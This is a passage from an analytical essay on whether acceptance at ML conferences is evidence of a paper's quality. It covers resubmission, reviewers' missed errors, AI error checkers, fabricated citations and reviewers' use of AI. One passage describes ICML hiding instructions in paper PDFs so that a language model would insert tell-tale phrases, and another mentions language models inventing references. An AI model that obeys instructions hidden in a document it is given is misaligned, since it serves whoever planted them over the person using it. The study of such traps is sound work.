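So far I have assumed that each paper is submitted only once. Authors can send a rejected paper to the next conference, and a reader who sees it in the proceedings usually doesn't know how many committees turned it down first. The next table allows up to three tries per paper, with the same acceptance chances of 65.4% and 8.5% each time. The last column starts from a probability of 25% before the first try.

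| What the reader knows | Chance if favoured | Chance if not | Ratio | Probability favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted on the first try | 65% | 8.5% | 7.7 | 72% |
| Accepted on the second try | 23% | 7.8% | 2.9 | 49% |
| Accepted on the third try | 7.8% | 7.1% | 1.1 | 27% |
| Accepted within three tries | 96% | 23% | 4.1 | 58% |
| Rejected three times | 4.2% | 77% | 0.05 | 2% |

After three tries, 96% of favoured papers and 23% of the others have been accepted, so the ratio for an acceptance drops to about 4, and the ratio for relevance drops from 1.4 to 1.3. An acceptance on the third try is almost worthless as evidence, because the two earlier rejections cancel it out. Three rejections in a row are much stronger evidence than one, but if a quarter of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 were favoured, more than 200 favoured papers would still be rejected three times in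 a row.

The ratio of 4 has to multiply the right starting odds. The 25% in the two equations was the share of favoured papers among all NeurIPS 2021 submissions, including papers already rejected elsewhere. Most resubmitted papers are not favoured, so favoured papers must be more common among new papers than among all submissions. If authors submitted each paper up to three times, and new papers arrived at a steady rate, the share among new papers would be 38%. A ratio of 4.1 raises 38% to 72%, the same figure as in the first calculation. Resubmission therefore doesn't make the average accepted paper any worse than that calculation suggests. The lower ratio matters to someone who has already formed a view of a new preprint and later learns only that a conference eventually accepted it. If that reader gave the preprint a 25% chance of being favoured, that chance should rise to 58%.

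Acceptance stops being evidence of quality if authors keep resubmitting rejected papers until they get in. *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) models authors who choose after each rejection between trying a prestigious conference again and settling for a venue that accepts everything. Let *V* be the value of the prestigious conference relative to the fallback, and let each round of delay multiply the value of publishing by *η*. An author who knows the paper's chances should keep trying if the chance of acceptance per round is above (1 − *η*)/(*V* − *η*). If a round of delay reduces the value by 10%, a chance of 8.5% is enough once the author values the conference about 2.1 times as much as the fallback. Every paper then gets in eventually, so the likelihood ratio is 1. In this model, weak papers stay out only if their authors choose not to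 submit them.

Real authors eventually give up on a rejected paper. *Queueing to publish in AI (and CS)* (Martínez-Rubio and Pokutta, 2025) simulates authors who stop after six tries. In each round, an average paper is five times as likely to be accepted as a bad one. With a 20% acceptance rate, about 76% of average papers and 23% of bad ones eventually get in, so the ratio of their chances falls from 5 to about 3.3. With a 35% acceptance rate, it falls to 2.4 because about 40% of bad papers get in.

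Assuming three tries is a simplification, but the model's prediction roughly matches what happened to the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. The model predicts that 24% of papers rejected once would be accepted within two more tries. Cortes and Lawrence searched for all 1,264 rejected papers and found 246 of them (19%) at nine outlets that had each published at least ten. They consider all nine outlets top-tier. They could not trace 584 of the papers. Only 61 had appeared at ICML, ICLR or a later NeurIPS, so other committees with different standards accepted most of the 246.

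The table also treats each committee as new and unaware of earlier decisions, which isn't always true. In 2021 NeurIPS asked area chairs whether they had handled an earlier version of a paper for another venue, and some conferences ask authors to declare previous rejections. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, 2020) describes a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 papers. Reviewers who were told that a paper had been rejected before gave it lower scores, especially for quality. If later committees are harsher on every resubmission, fewer papers get in on the second or third try, and the ratio for an eventual acceptance stays closer to 7.7.

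### Revision between tries

The assumption that authors submit the same paper each time matters a great deal. If revision turned one in six of the rejected papers that weren't favoured into favoured ones, a paper accepted on its second try would have a 73% chance of being favoured, compared with 49% without revision. An earlier rejection would then be almost no evidence against the paper, because the rejected version was often worse.

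Evidence on how much authors revise is limited. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, traced 446 ICLR papers that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns and that were then rejected or withdrawn. In the later public versions, 49% of papers showed no change related to the concern, and another 34% changed mainly how the authors discussed it. Only 17% changed the methods or procedures that had raised the concern. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the reviews, and not every change would turn a paper into one that committees favour.

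Authors may also respond more to technical criticism than to ethics flags, particularly since usually only one reviewer had raised the ethical concern. Of the three authors whom Nishi and colleagues interviewed, one rewrote the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged, another added tables and metrics, and the third recruited 5,000 participants for another round of annotation.

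A rejected paper can later succeed without major changes. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) cites a paper by Qi and colleagues on the safety alignment of language models. NeurIPS rejected the Qi paper in 2024, but it won a best paper award at ICLR 2025, and its senior author said the key contributions had not changed significantly. This is one case, picked because it is striking, but such cases are unsurprising under the two-kind model, since committees reject about 35% of favoured papers on any given try.

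### Known authors and surprising claims

A reader rarely starts from the average for all submissions. Someone who knows the authors' earlier work might give a new paper a 60% chance of being favoured. Acceptance would raise this to 92% and rejection would lower it to 36%. A reader who started at 5%, perhaps because the paper seemed weak, would move to 29% after an acceptance and 2% after a rejection. The likelihood ratio for acceptance is 7.7 in both cases.

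The ratio stays the same because it compares how committees treat favoured papers with how they treat others. The prior is the reader's opinion of how likely the paper is to belong to each group, which has no effect on the committee. Fenton and Neil (2021) note in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* that forensic experts often present a DNA match in the same way.

When the ratio is close to 1, the reader's final belief depends mostly on the prior. Suppose a safety paper reports a surprising result that a reader thinks has a 5% chance of being correct, and acceptance is as weak a signal of correctness as it was of relevance in the example above, with a ratio of 1.4. Acceptance then raises the probability to 7%. To reach 50%, the reader would need evidence with a ratio of 19.

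The ratio can change if committees themselves treat such papers differently. They might demand more evidence for a surprising claim, or recognise a famous author from a preprint despite double-blind review. If this halved or doubled the chances of acceptance for good and bad papers alike, the ratio would stay the same. If extra checking of surprising results mainly lowered the chances of incorrect ones, acceptance would be stronger evidence than usual. If a famous name mainly helped weak papers get in, acceptance would be weaker evidence for that author's work, though the reader might still be right to start with a high opinion of it.

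## What reviewers check, and whether they catch errors

Reviewers can judge whether a paper is clear and new, and whether its tables support its claims, because they can see all of this in the main text. They are much worse at finding mistakes. When researchers have planted errors in papers, reviewers have missed most of them. Published papers also contain many errors that a careful reader could find.

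### What a reviewer can see

From nine pages of text, a reviewer of the invented probe paper can tell whether the results table supports the claims in the abstract, whether the team compared its probe with a baseline, and whether someone has already published the same idea. A thorough reviewer may also want ablations, which repeat an experiment with one part of the method removed to test whether that part matters. The ICML 2026 review form, which Kim and colleagues reproduce, covers most of this under soundness and originality.

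Reviewers can't detect other problems from the text alone. If the training data had included copies of the test questions, the paper would still report 95% accuracy and the table would look normal. A reviewer would have to inspect the data or rerun the code to find the error. Reviewers also can't tell from a tidy table whether a safety test measures what its authors say it does. ICML expected its reviewers to read the whole main text, "but not necessarily appendices and supplementary material". Authors usually put full proofs and experimental details in the appendix, so a reviewer could follow the rules without reading the proof of the main theorem.

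Kim and colleagues report that the 17,310 main-track reviewers wrote 90,822 reviews, a little over five each. The average review was about 3,500 characters, or roughly 550 words. These figures give some idea of the workload, but Kim and colleagues did not ask reviewers how many hours they spent on each paper. Of the reviewers and chairs who gave their PhD status in a survey afterwards, 36% did not have a PhD yet.

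Reviewers' own confidence ratings suggest that many of them don't check the details. On ICML's scale from 1 to 5, reviewers who did not carefully check the mathematics should choose 3 or lower, and only the description of a 5 says that the reviewer checked it carefully. The average rating was about 3.6. These ratings are not a reliable guide to the quality of a particular review, though. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, the computer scientist Nihar Shah found no correlation between reviewers' stated confidence and the quality of their reviews, as judged by criteria such as the absence of false claims.

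### What goes with acceptance

Acceptance decisions are also evidence of what committees respond to. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,358 submissions to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, along with their reviews and the authors' replies. Papers that were more clearly written were more likely to be accepted, as were papers posted as preprints.

The discussion with reviewers mattered most for lower-scoring papers. Papers with an average score of 6 or below were more likely to be accepted if their authors replied faster and at greater length. For papers above 6, speed and length made no clear difference, and papers with long exchanges were rejected more often. Among borderline papers, with averages from 5 to 6, committees accepted 35% of those with reviews that were mostly positive in tone and 19% of those with mostly negative reviews. Reviewers' confidence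 was almost the same for accepted (3.58) and rejected (3.61) borderline papers.

Jung and colleagues call the reply stage "decisive", but their data can't show that replies cause acceptance. Authors can answer quickly and fully when the criticism is easy to answer, which is more likely if the paper is sound. A long argument over a high-scoring paper may mean that someone has found a real problem. Some of the associations are also small. About 44% of papers submitted at least a week before the deadline were accepted, compared with about 43% of last-minute papers. Kevin Boudreau, who reviewed published randomised experiments on working peer review systems, notes that there has been little causal research on peer review.

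Even as correlations, these results are relevant to whether acceptance is evidence of correctness. Clear writing and full replies take effort, and authors who make that effort may also be careful with their experiments. Committees could then favour correct papers without checking them closely. This indirect evidence probably gets weaker as AI makes polished prose easier to produce. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) describes an analysis of ICLR 2026 submissions in which 9% of papers were more than half AI-written.

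### Planted errors

Inserting errors into papers is the most direct way to test whether reviewers catch them. Shah's survey of research on peer review describes such an experiment at a major machine learning conference. According to a summary by Kim and colleagues, who include Shah, only one of 79 reviews identified an inserted flaw.

Makkuni (2025), in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*, gives more detail in a student newspaper's account of a talk by Shah. The team used three papers, with errors that ranged from blatant to extremely subtle, and the count of 79 refers to the blatant one. According to Makkuni, 54 reviewers made no comment on the part with the error, 19 thought it was sound, and one remarked that it looked "really fishy". (These figures add up to 74, and the article doesn't account for the other five.)

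One in 79 is 1.3%, but with a sample this small, the true rate for that flaw could plausibly be as high as 7%. It was also only one flaw in one paper, and reviewers might catch other flaws more often.

Trials in medicine found higher rates. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises one in which 221 reviewers for a general medical journal found an average of two of the eight weaknesses inserted into a manuscript, and 16% of the reviewers found none. In another trial, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of nine major errors. Short training courses helped only modestly.

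Several reviewers should together catch more errors than one would. The table below shows what these rates would mean for a committee of four if each reviewer had the same independent chance of noticing a serious error. In this calculation, the committee rejects the paper if anyone notices a serious error, and otherwise accepts it as often as it accepts correct papers. If the committee catches a share *d* of serious errors, the likelihood ratio of acceptance for correctness is 1/(1 − *d*). The last column uses an invented prior probability of 60% that the paper is correct.

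| Chance that one reviewer notices | Chance that at least one of four notices | Likelihood ratio | Probability correct after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (1 in 79) | 5% | 1.05 | 61% |
| 7% (upper end for that experiment) | 25% | 1.3 | 67% |
| 25% (first medical trial) | 68% | 3.2 | 83% |

The answer ranges from almost no evidence to fairly good evidence, depending on which experiment's errors resemble the one in question. The last row probably overstates how often committees catch errors, because some errors are harder to see than others and four reviewers will tend to miss the same ones. But the method also ignores every other difference between correct and incorrect papers. A team that makes a serious mistake may also write a confused paper with weak baselines, and a committee can reject it for those reasons without finding the mistake. This would raise the ratio in all three rows.

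Reviewers sometimes find serious errors. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, for example, only one of two committees caught incorrect proofs. Such cases are consistent with any of the middling rates in the table.

AI systems already do well on some planted errors. According to Makkuni, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, caught the blatant error in Shah's experiment every time, but caught the less obvious one only after the prompt directed it to the relevant passage. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, but Litvak did not measure how often the systems raised false alarms.

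### Mistakes in published papers

Researchers have also looked for real errors, rather than planted ones, in papers that passed review. Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, examined 49 papers that used machine learning to predict software defects. They checked whether the reported numbers were possible, for example whether proportions that had to add up to one did. They found demonstrable errors in 22 of the papers without needing the original data or code.

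Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, did this on a much larger scale with an AI checker built on GPT-5. One copy of the model read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, faulty derivations, and numbers that differed between text and table. A second copy removed false alarms from the list. Both had instructions to ignore matters of judgement, including experimental design, novelty and writing quality.

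The sample had 2,500 published papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99% of papers. A little over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas.

The second model also marked mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change some results, alter how readers interpret them, or cause confusion that isn't obvious.

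| Where published | Papers checked | Flagged mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2025 | 1,600 | 4.5 | 23.8% |
| NeurIPS, 2021–2025 | 500 | 4.7 | 30.8% |
| TMLR, 2022–2025 | 400 | 5.3 | 36.0% |

Bianchi and colleagues manually reviewed all 316 mistakes the checker had flagged in 60 papers, each with at least one potentially substantive flag. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. Most of the false alarms came from unusual notation or errors in converting the PDF to text. The researchers then planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the true average is between six and seven mistakes per paper.

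These rates are somewhat uncertain. The people who confirmed the mistakes had built the checker and could see its reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also drew all 60 papers from those with a potentially substantive flag, so precision could differ for the rest. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

The 31% figure for NeurIPS is not the share of papers with wrong results. Most of the flagged mistakes were minor, and some of the potentially substantive ones would only mislead a reader about a detail. For instance, one ICLR paper listed a dataset as having 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Both the checker and the human reviewer classed this as substantive because it could confuse readers.

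The checker and the human reviewers also disagreed about which mistakes were serious. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. If the 17% false-alarm rate also applies to the checker's substantive flags, about two-thirds of those flags are real mistakes that the reviewers would consider serious. The checker also misses some mistakes and underrates others, so the true share of papers with a serious mistake could be above or below 31%.

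Many of the mistakes were easy to repair. Fixing one ICLR 2024 proof, for example, only required replacing an equals sign with "less than or equal to" and adding a missing absolute value. Bianchi and colleagues assessed the checker's suggested fixes for 240 confirmed mistakes and judged 157 of them correct, or 65%. (Their headline figure of 75.8% excludes 33 mistakes for which the checker suggested no fix.)

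Some mistakes were much worse. An ICLR 2021 paper contains a theorem that a certain kind of neural network never gives two different graphs the same representation, as long as each of its component functions keeps different inputs apart. The reviewers found a short counterexample:

- Two graphs each consist of two unconnected nodes. The nodes carry the numbers 0 and 2 in the first graph, and 1 and 3 in the second.
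- The network has one layer, which turns 0 into 1, 1 into 0, 2 into 3 and 3 into 2. The first graph's nodes become 1 and 3, and the second's become 0 and 2.
- The network then pools the numbers from before and after this layer. It gets 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs, so it cannot tell them apart.

An ICLR 2020 paper on control has an error that invalidates three of its four main theoretical results. The proof compares a fixed sequence of actions with actions chosen at random from a continuous range, and it relies on a limit to how much likelier any action is under the first than under the second. No such limit exists, because the fixed sequence puts all of its probability on a single action, which has a probability of zero under random choice.

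Both faulty proofs were in appendices, which ICML's rules would let a reviewer skip. A wrong theorem doesn't necessarily mean the method fails in practice, since the experiments may still show that it works. The error matters more if the theorem is the reason to trust the method in untested cases.

Prizes do not rule out such problems. *Position* lists prominent papers that other researchers later contested, including one that won an ICML 2023 outstanding paper award. In another case on the list, critics showed that a proof assumed something stronger than the result it was supposed to establish. The cases are hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are.

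### Why error counts do not measure the filter

Bianchi and colleagues did not check any rejected papers, so their study shows what gets through review but not how well review separates sound papers from unsound ones. Judging that requires knowing how common the same mistakes are among rejected papers.

Suppose a conference accepts 25% of submissions and 31% of the accepted papers contain a substantive mistake. If 31% of rejected papers also contain one, acceptance is no evidence about whether a paper has such a mistake. If 50% of rejected papers do, acceptance is evidence that a paper is free of such mistakes, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. The ratio could also be below 1, because committees may like papers with a lot of mathematics, and every extra formula is another chance to make a mistake. If only 20% of rejected papers had substantive mistakes, the ratio would be about 0.7, and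 acceptance would slightly lower the probability that a paper was free of them.

Flagged mistakes rose from 3.8 per paper at NeurIPS in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, and from 4.1 at ICLR in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025. Longer appendices don't fully explain this, because the NeurIPS figures also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Reviewers may have become less careful, but authors may equally have rushed more or put more formulas and results on each page. The earlier evidence that committees disagree about as much as they used to doesn't show whether reviewers became less careful, because two committees can agree just as often while both miss more errors.

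### Fabricated references

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text, checked 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*, GPTZero confirmed at least 100 fabricated citations in 51 papers, or about 1% of those it checked. Some of the citations were crude fakes that named "John Doe" as an author.

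People disagree about how much false references matter. A false reference does not change a paper's proofs or experiments, and an author who asked an AI tool to tidy the bibliography may have been careful with everything else. But a made-up reference is very easy to check, and finding one in a published paper means the authors did not check it. A reader could reasonably wonder what else they left unchecked, especially if the nonexistent source was supposed to support a step in the argument.

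The finding is weaker evidence about reviewers. They have little reason to look up every reference in a long bibliography, and a reviewer who doesn't may still study the main results closely. As with the AI checker, the analysis covers only accepted papers, so it doesn't show whether committees rejected many other papers with invented references or hardly any.

### When reviewers use AI

Reviewers now use language models too, so an acceptance may not reflect only the reviewers' own judgement. ICML 2026 had two sets of rules. One banned reviewers from using language models. The other let them use the models to understand a paper and its related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

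Kim and colleagues tested these rules in a randomised trial. Of the papers whose authors accepted either policy, they randomly assigned 10% to the ban and left the rest under the permissive rules.

| | Ban (1,686 papers) | Limited use allowed (15,191 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Average review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

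The rules made almost no difference to decisions. Area chairs rated reviews written under the permissive rules slightly higher, but about half of that gap disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for review length. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS had shown that evaluators give higher ratings to reviews padded with no useful information.

Many reviewers admitted in the anonymous survey that they had broken the rules. Of those under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive rules reported at least one forbidden use. Respondents often blamed the workload or said they were unsure what was allowed. The survey may understate how many people ignored the ban, because an AI-text detector classed only about half of the sampled reviews of papers under the ban as entirely human-written, though such detectors make mistakes.

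ICML hid instructions in the PDF of each paper covered by its ban on reviewing with language models, so that a model given the file would include two particular phrases in its output. This trap caught some of the reviewers who broke the ban. The organisers identified 398 who had submitted papers of their own and rejected 497 of those papers as a penalty. NeurIPS also used hidden prompts in 2026, and The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports complaints from reviewers. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, objected that such a trap "presumes bad faith".

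Because so many people broke the rules, the trial is better evidence about the effect of the rules than about the effect of AI. Kim and colleagues also randomised individual reviewers and compared reviews of the same paper from both groups. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.071. What this implies about AI use depends on how much the rules changed behaviour. The detector classified 48% of reviews in one group and 35% in the other as entirely human-written, a gap of 13 points. If the rules affected only those 13% of reviews, AI could have shifted their scores by as much as half a point on the six-point scale without the trial detecting it. The survey suggests a much larger gap, with 22.5% of reviewers using AI under the ban and 91.5% under the permissive rules. In that case, the average shift could hardly have been more than a tenth of a point.

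Unchanged scores also don't show whether reviewers who use AI catch more errors. Under the permissive rules, 41% of reviewers said they had used a model to check technical correctness, which the rules neither allowed nor forbade, so some were evidently trying to catch more. The trial did not measure whether they succeeded. Kim and colleagues describe a NeurIPS 2026 experiment that compares reviewers who work without AI, who use it freely, and who use it in a structured form. It was still under way in September 2026.

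### What review does before publication

Review could improve papers in two ways that a count of the errors reviewers miss doesn't measure. Reviewers suggest corrections, and authors who expect criticism may check their work more carefully or hold back a weak paper.

Better reviews could make the first effect stronger. Kim and colleagues cite a randomised trial on more than 20,000 ICLR 2025 reviews in which some reviewers received automated feedback on their drafts. Of those reviewers, 27% revised their reviews, and evaluators who did not know which version they were reading found the revised ones more informative. It is less certain that authors act on good advice. Among the rejected ICLR papers with ethical concerns discussed in the previous section, only 17% had changes to the methods or procedures in question. Authors may do more when their paper is accepted, since they have to prepare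 a final version anyway. Bianchi and colleagues counted the mistakes that remained in published papers after any such corrections.

The second effect is harder to measure, because nobody sees the papers that authors decide not to submit or the mistakes they fix before submitting. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, machine learning researchers said making reviews public can help deter careless AI-generated submissions. But deterrence has limits when authors can send a rejected paper to one conference after another. Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026.

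If the prospect of review makes authors more careful, it improves rejected papers as well as accepted ones. Suppose half of all papers would have a correct main result if nobody expected a review, and that expecting one raises this to 60%. If committees catch a quarter of serious errors, as in the second row of the earlier table, and accept 25% of correct papers, then 67% of accepted papers and 58% of rejected ones are correct. The figure for rejected papers is eight points above the 50% for all papers without the prospect of review, and that gain is almost as large as the nine-point gap between accepted and rejected papers.

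## Later influence, and the work that is rejected or never submitted

Accepted papers receive more citations than rejected ones, partly because acceptance itself brings readers. Among accepted papers, review scores poorly predict later influence. Conferences have also rejected some very influential papers, and AI safety researchers publish a good deal of work without submitting it to a conference.

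### The 2014 papers, seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for all 414 papers presented at NeurIPS 2014, not just those in their experiment. They used the logarithm of each count so that a few very highly cited papers would not dominate. The correlation between a paper's average review score and its later citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05, so they detected no relationship.

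Reviewers' yes-or-no answers about whether each paper might have a major impact predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor (0.25). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence partly reflects clear writing, which makes a paper easier to judge and to cite.

Of the 680 rejected papers that Cortes and Lawrence could trace, 427 had appeared at other venues and the rest existed only as preprints or standalone PDFs. Among the 680, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 review identified poor papers well but did badly at identifying good ones.

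### How selection hides a correlation

Part of that contrast would appear even if reviewers judged strong and weak papers equally well. Accepted papers mostly have high scores, so their scores vary little. Other influences on citations, such as topic and timing, then obscure any relationship between scores and citations.

Suppose that scores and log citations follow bell curves, that their correlation across all submissions is 0.30, and that the conference accepts exactly the top quarter by score. The standard deviation of scores among accepted papers is then 49% of what it was among all submissions, and among rejected papers it is 73%. If *r* is the correlation for all submissions and *u* is the fraction of the standard deviation that remains, the correlation within a group is:

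*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

This gives 0.15 for accepted papers and 0.22 for rejected ones. The 0.22 matches what Cortes and Lawrence found, but the 0.15 is about two standard errors above their 0.05. Selection therefore explains some, but probably not all, of the gap between 0.05 and 0.22. Real area chairs don't decide by score alone, so accepted papers have a wider range of scores, which makes the 0.05 a little harder to explain.

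### Newer studies of scores and citations

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2020) compared review scores with citations per day for papers submitted to ICLR 2020. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) looked at accepted papers from several years, excluding those with no citations.

| Papers | Study | Correlation of scores with citations |
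|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014, accepted | Cortes and Lawrence | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2014, rejected and later found | Cortes and Lawrence | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2020, all submissions | Tran and colleagues | 0.46 |
| ICLR 2020, accepted as posters | Tran and colleagues | 0.17 |
| ICLR 2020, rejected or withdrawn | Tran and colleagues | 0.22 |
| ICLR 2018–2023, accepted, by year | Hoepner and colleagues | 0.12 to 0.19 |
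| NeurIPS 2021–2023, accepted, by year | Hoepner and colleagues | 0.09 to 0.10 |

The NeurIPS figures from 2021 to 2023 come from more than 2,000 papers a year, enough to show that the correlation between scores and citations is small but not zero. The 2014 result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.1, so the correlation is better described as very weak than as absent. A correlation of 0.1 means scores account for about 1% of the variation in log citations.

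The ICLR 2020 figures are also only weak evidence that reviewers are better at judging poor papers. The correlation was slightly higher among rejected papers (0.22) than among accepted ones (0.17), but selection alone would produce a difference in that direction.

Being selected for an oral presentation is somewhat more informative. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) collected 1,014 orals and 260 of the most-cited papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2025. The two groups shared 49 papers, which is 19% of the most-cited group, while orals make up only a few percent of accepted papers. The most-cited papers were therefore several times more likely than other accepted papers to have been orals. Some of this difference may come from the publicity an oral brings, since second committees in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment were hardly more favorable to highlighted papers than to ordinary posters.

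Authors may know better than reviewers which of their papers will matter. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked people with several submissions to ICML 2023 to rank them, then counted citations over 16 months. Accepted papers that authors ranked first averaged 27.4 citations, and those ranked last averaged 13.8. When the researchers split each author's accepted papers by final review score instead, the averages were 25.6 and 17.6, a gap that could be due to chance.

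Authors did better in this comparison largely because of one paper with 979 citations. Its authors ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers scored it below the others. Assuming it counts once in each average, removing it would leave a gap of about 10 citations for authors' rankings and 11 for review scores. The authors' advantage is more convincing among rejected papers, where their favourites averaged 12.4 citations and their least favourites 6.4. Among the same authors' rejected papers, those with higher final review scores averaged 10.0 citations and those with lower scores averaged 9.2.

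Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, not whether it changes the direction of research. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, tried to measure that change for ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Huang used chains of citations to give each paper two positions, one based on the work that led up to it and one based on the work that followed, and counted a paper as disruptive if the two were far apart. Review scores had essentially no correlation with disruptiveness (0.005 at most), and accepted and rejected papers were almost equally disruptive on average.

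Huang's disruptiveness results are weaker evidence against reviewers than they seem. Huang could calculate disruptiveness for 77% of accepted papers but only 55% of the others, because many rejected papers were missing from the citation network. The missing papers probably include many that nobody found useful. Some celebrated papers also score low on the measure. One ICLR best-paper winner, on a method for generating images, is at the 26th percentile because later work stayed close to the work that the paper had built on.

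### Why citations are a poor measure for safety research

Acceptance can raise a paper's citations without the paper being any better. In the ICLR 2020 data, citation rates jump sharply between rejected and accepted papers, and Tran and colleagues attribute most of the overall correlation of 0.46 to publicity from the conference. That probably overstates the effect of publicity. By the formula above, selection alone would reduce 0.46 to about 0.25 among accepted papers and 0.35 among rejected ones. The observed figures are lower still (0.17 and 0.22), so publicity may have a real effect. But committees may also have recognised merits that the scores didn't capture, and the data can't distinguish these explanations.

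*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that papers at more selective conferences tend to be cited more. This could be because strict review picks out influential papers, because a prestigious conference makes papers more visible and credible, or because authors send work to less selective conferences when they expect few people to cite it. Testing these explanations properly would require a conference to accept some papers at random.

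Papers on popular topics also get more citations. Hoepner and colleagues note that this can distort comparisons at broad conferences such as ICLR and NeurIPS. When they split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between citations and scores rose in some fields and vanished in others. A safety paper on a topic that few people study has few potential citers, however useful it is to them.

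The people who most need a safety result may not write papers about it. Cortes and Lawrence point out that citations miss a paper's use in industry and public policy. If two AI companies read the invented probe paper and changed how they monitor their models, the effect would be important but might not produce a single citation. By contrast, almost everyone who runs a popular set of harmful test prompts cites it, including researchers who think it measures the wrong thing.

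Huang found that papers on safe reinforcement learning, which aims to train systems that avoid dangerous actions, ranked on average nine percentile points higher for disruptiveness than for review scores. Text-to-video papers ranked about 27 points lower. This fits the complaint that reviewers favour fashionable topics, but the disruptiveness measure has the problems described above, and safe reinforcement learning is a small part of AI safety.

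### Influential papers that committees rejected

The best-known safety example of success after rejection is *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025), discussed earlier. The researchers argue that safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a model's answer. They call this "shallow safety alignment" and link it to several known ways of getting models to ignore their safety training.

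The paper won one of three Outstanding Paper awards at ICLR after NeurIPS rejected it. ICLR (2025) chose the winners from an initial pool of 36 papers that area chairs had recommended or reviewers had scored exceptionally highly. The public evidence for the rejection is a post by Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's authors, cited in *Position*. NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, so a post like this may be the only evidence of a rejection that outsiders can see.

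Other cases come from machine learning in general. *Position* lists the paper that introduced knowledge distillation, a now-standard technique in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. NeurIPS rejected that paper in 2014. *Position* also lists distributed Shampoo, a training algorithm that ICLR rejected in 2021 and that later won a competition for such algorithms. A forum user called river describes ICLR's 2024 rejection of Mamba, an alternative to the usual language model design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

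These cases show that committees can reject important work, but not how often they do. People notice a rejected paper only after it becomes famous, and nobody keeps a list of the papers that were rightly rejected. ICLR did not accept 24,900 of the papers submitted to it between 2017 and 2025. If one in a thousand of those became famous, critics would have about 25 striking stories from a single conference.

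Su and colleagues come closer to measuring a rate, because they followed a group of papers from submission. Of 1,527 submissions to ICML 2023 with usable citation data, 22 had more than 150 citations after 16 months. The conference had accepted 15 of these, and the other seven were rejected or withdrawn.

About a third of the most-cited papers were not accepted, but a rejected paper's chance of becoming one of them is much lower. If ICML accepted 40% of the 1,527 papers (an invented figure, set above the conference's usual acceptance rate because accepted papers are easier to trace), then 2.5% of accepted papers and 0.8% of the others passed 150 citations. Accepted papers would be about three times as likely to pass that mark, and some of that advantage would be due to the publicity of acceptance. The study may also miss some rejected papers that did well later, because it dropped any whose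 title or author list had changed.

Controversial papers may be more likely to be rejected and then succeed. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) found that highly cited submissions to ICLR tended to have more varied review scores. For ICLR papers, a reader can look up the scores and see whether reviewers disagreed or all disliked the paper. The scores also show how close the paper came to acceptance. Huang found that rejected papers with scores near those of a typical accepted paper had a median of about nine citations, compared with about five for those with clearly lower scores.

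Less is known about what happens to most rejected papers. Huang reports that 71% of the 24,900 never reappeared as preprints or in other indexed outlets. But the same study has citation data for 13,716 of them, or 55%, which is hard to reconcile with only 29% reappearing. Some of those may be records of the original ICLR submission, but the 71% is probably too high. Cortes and Lawrence lost track of nearly half of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014. Neither they nor Huang can tell how many of the missing papers contained a useful result.

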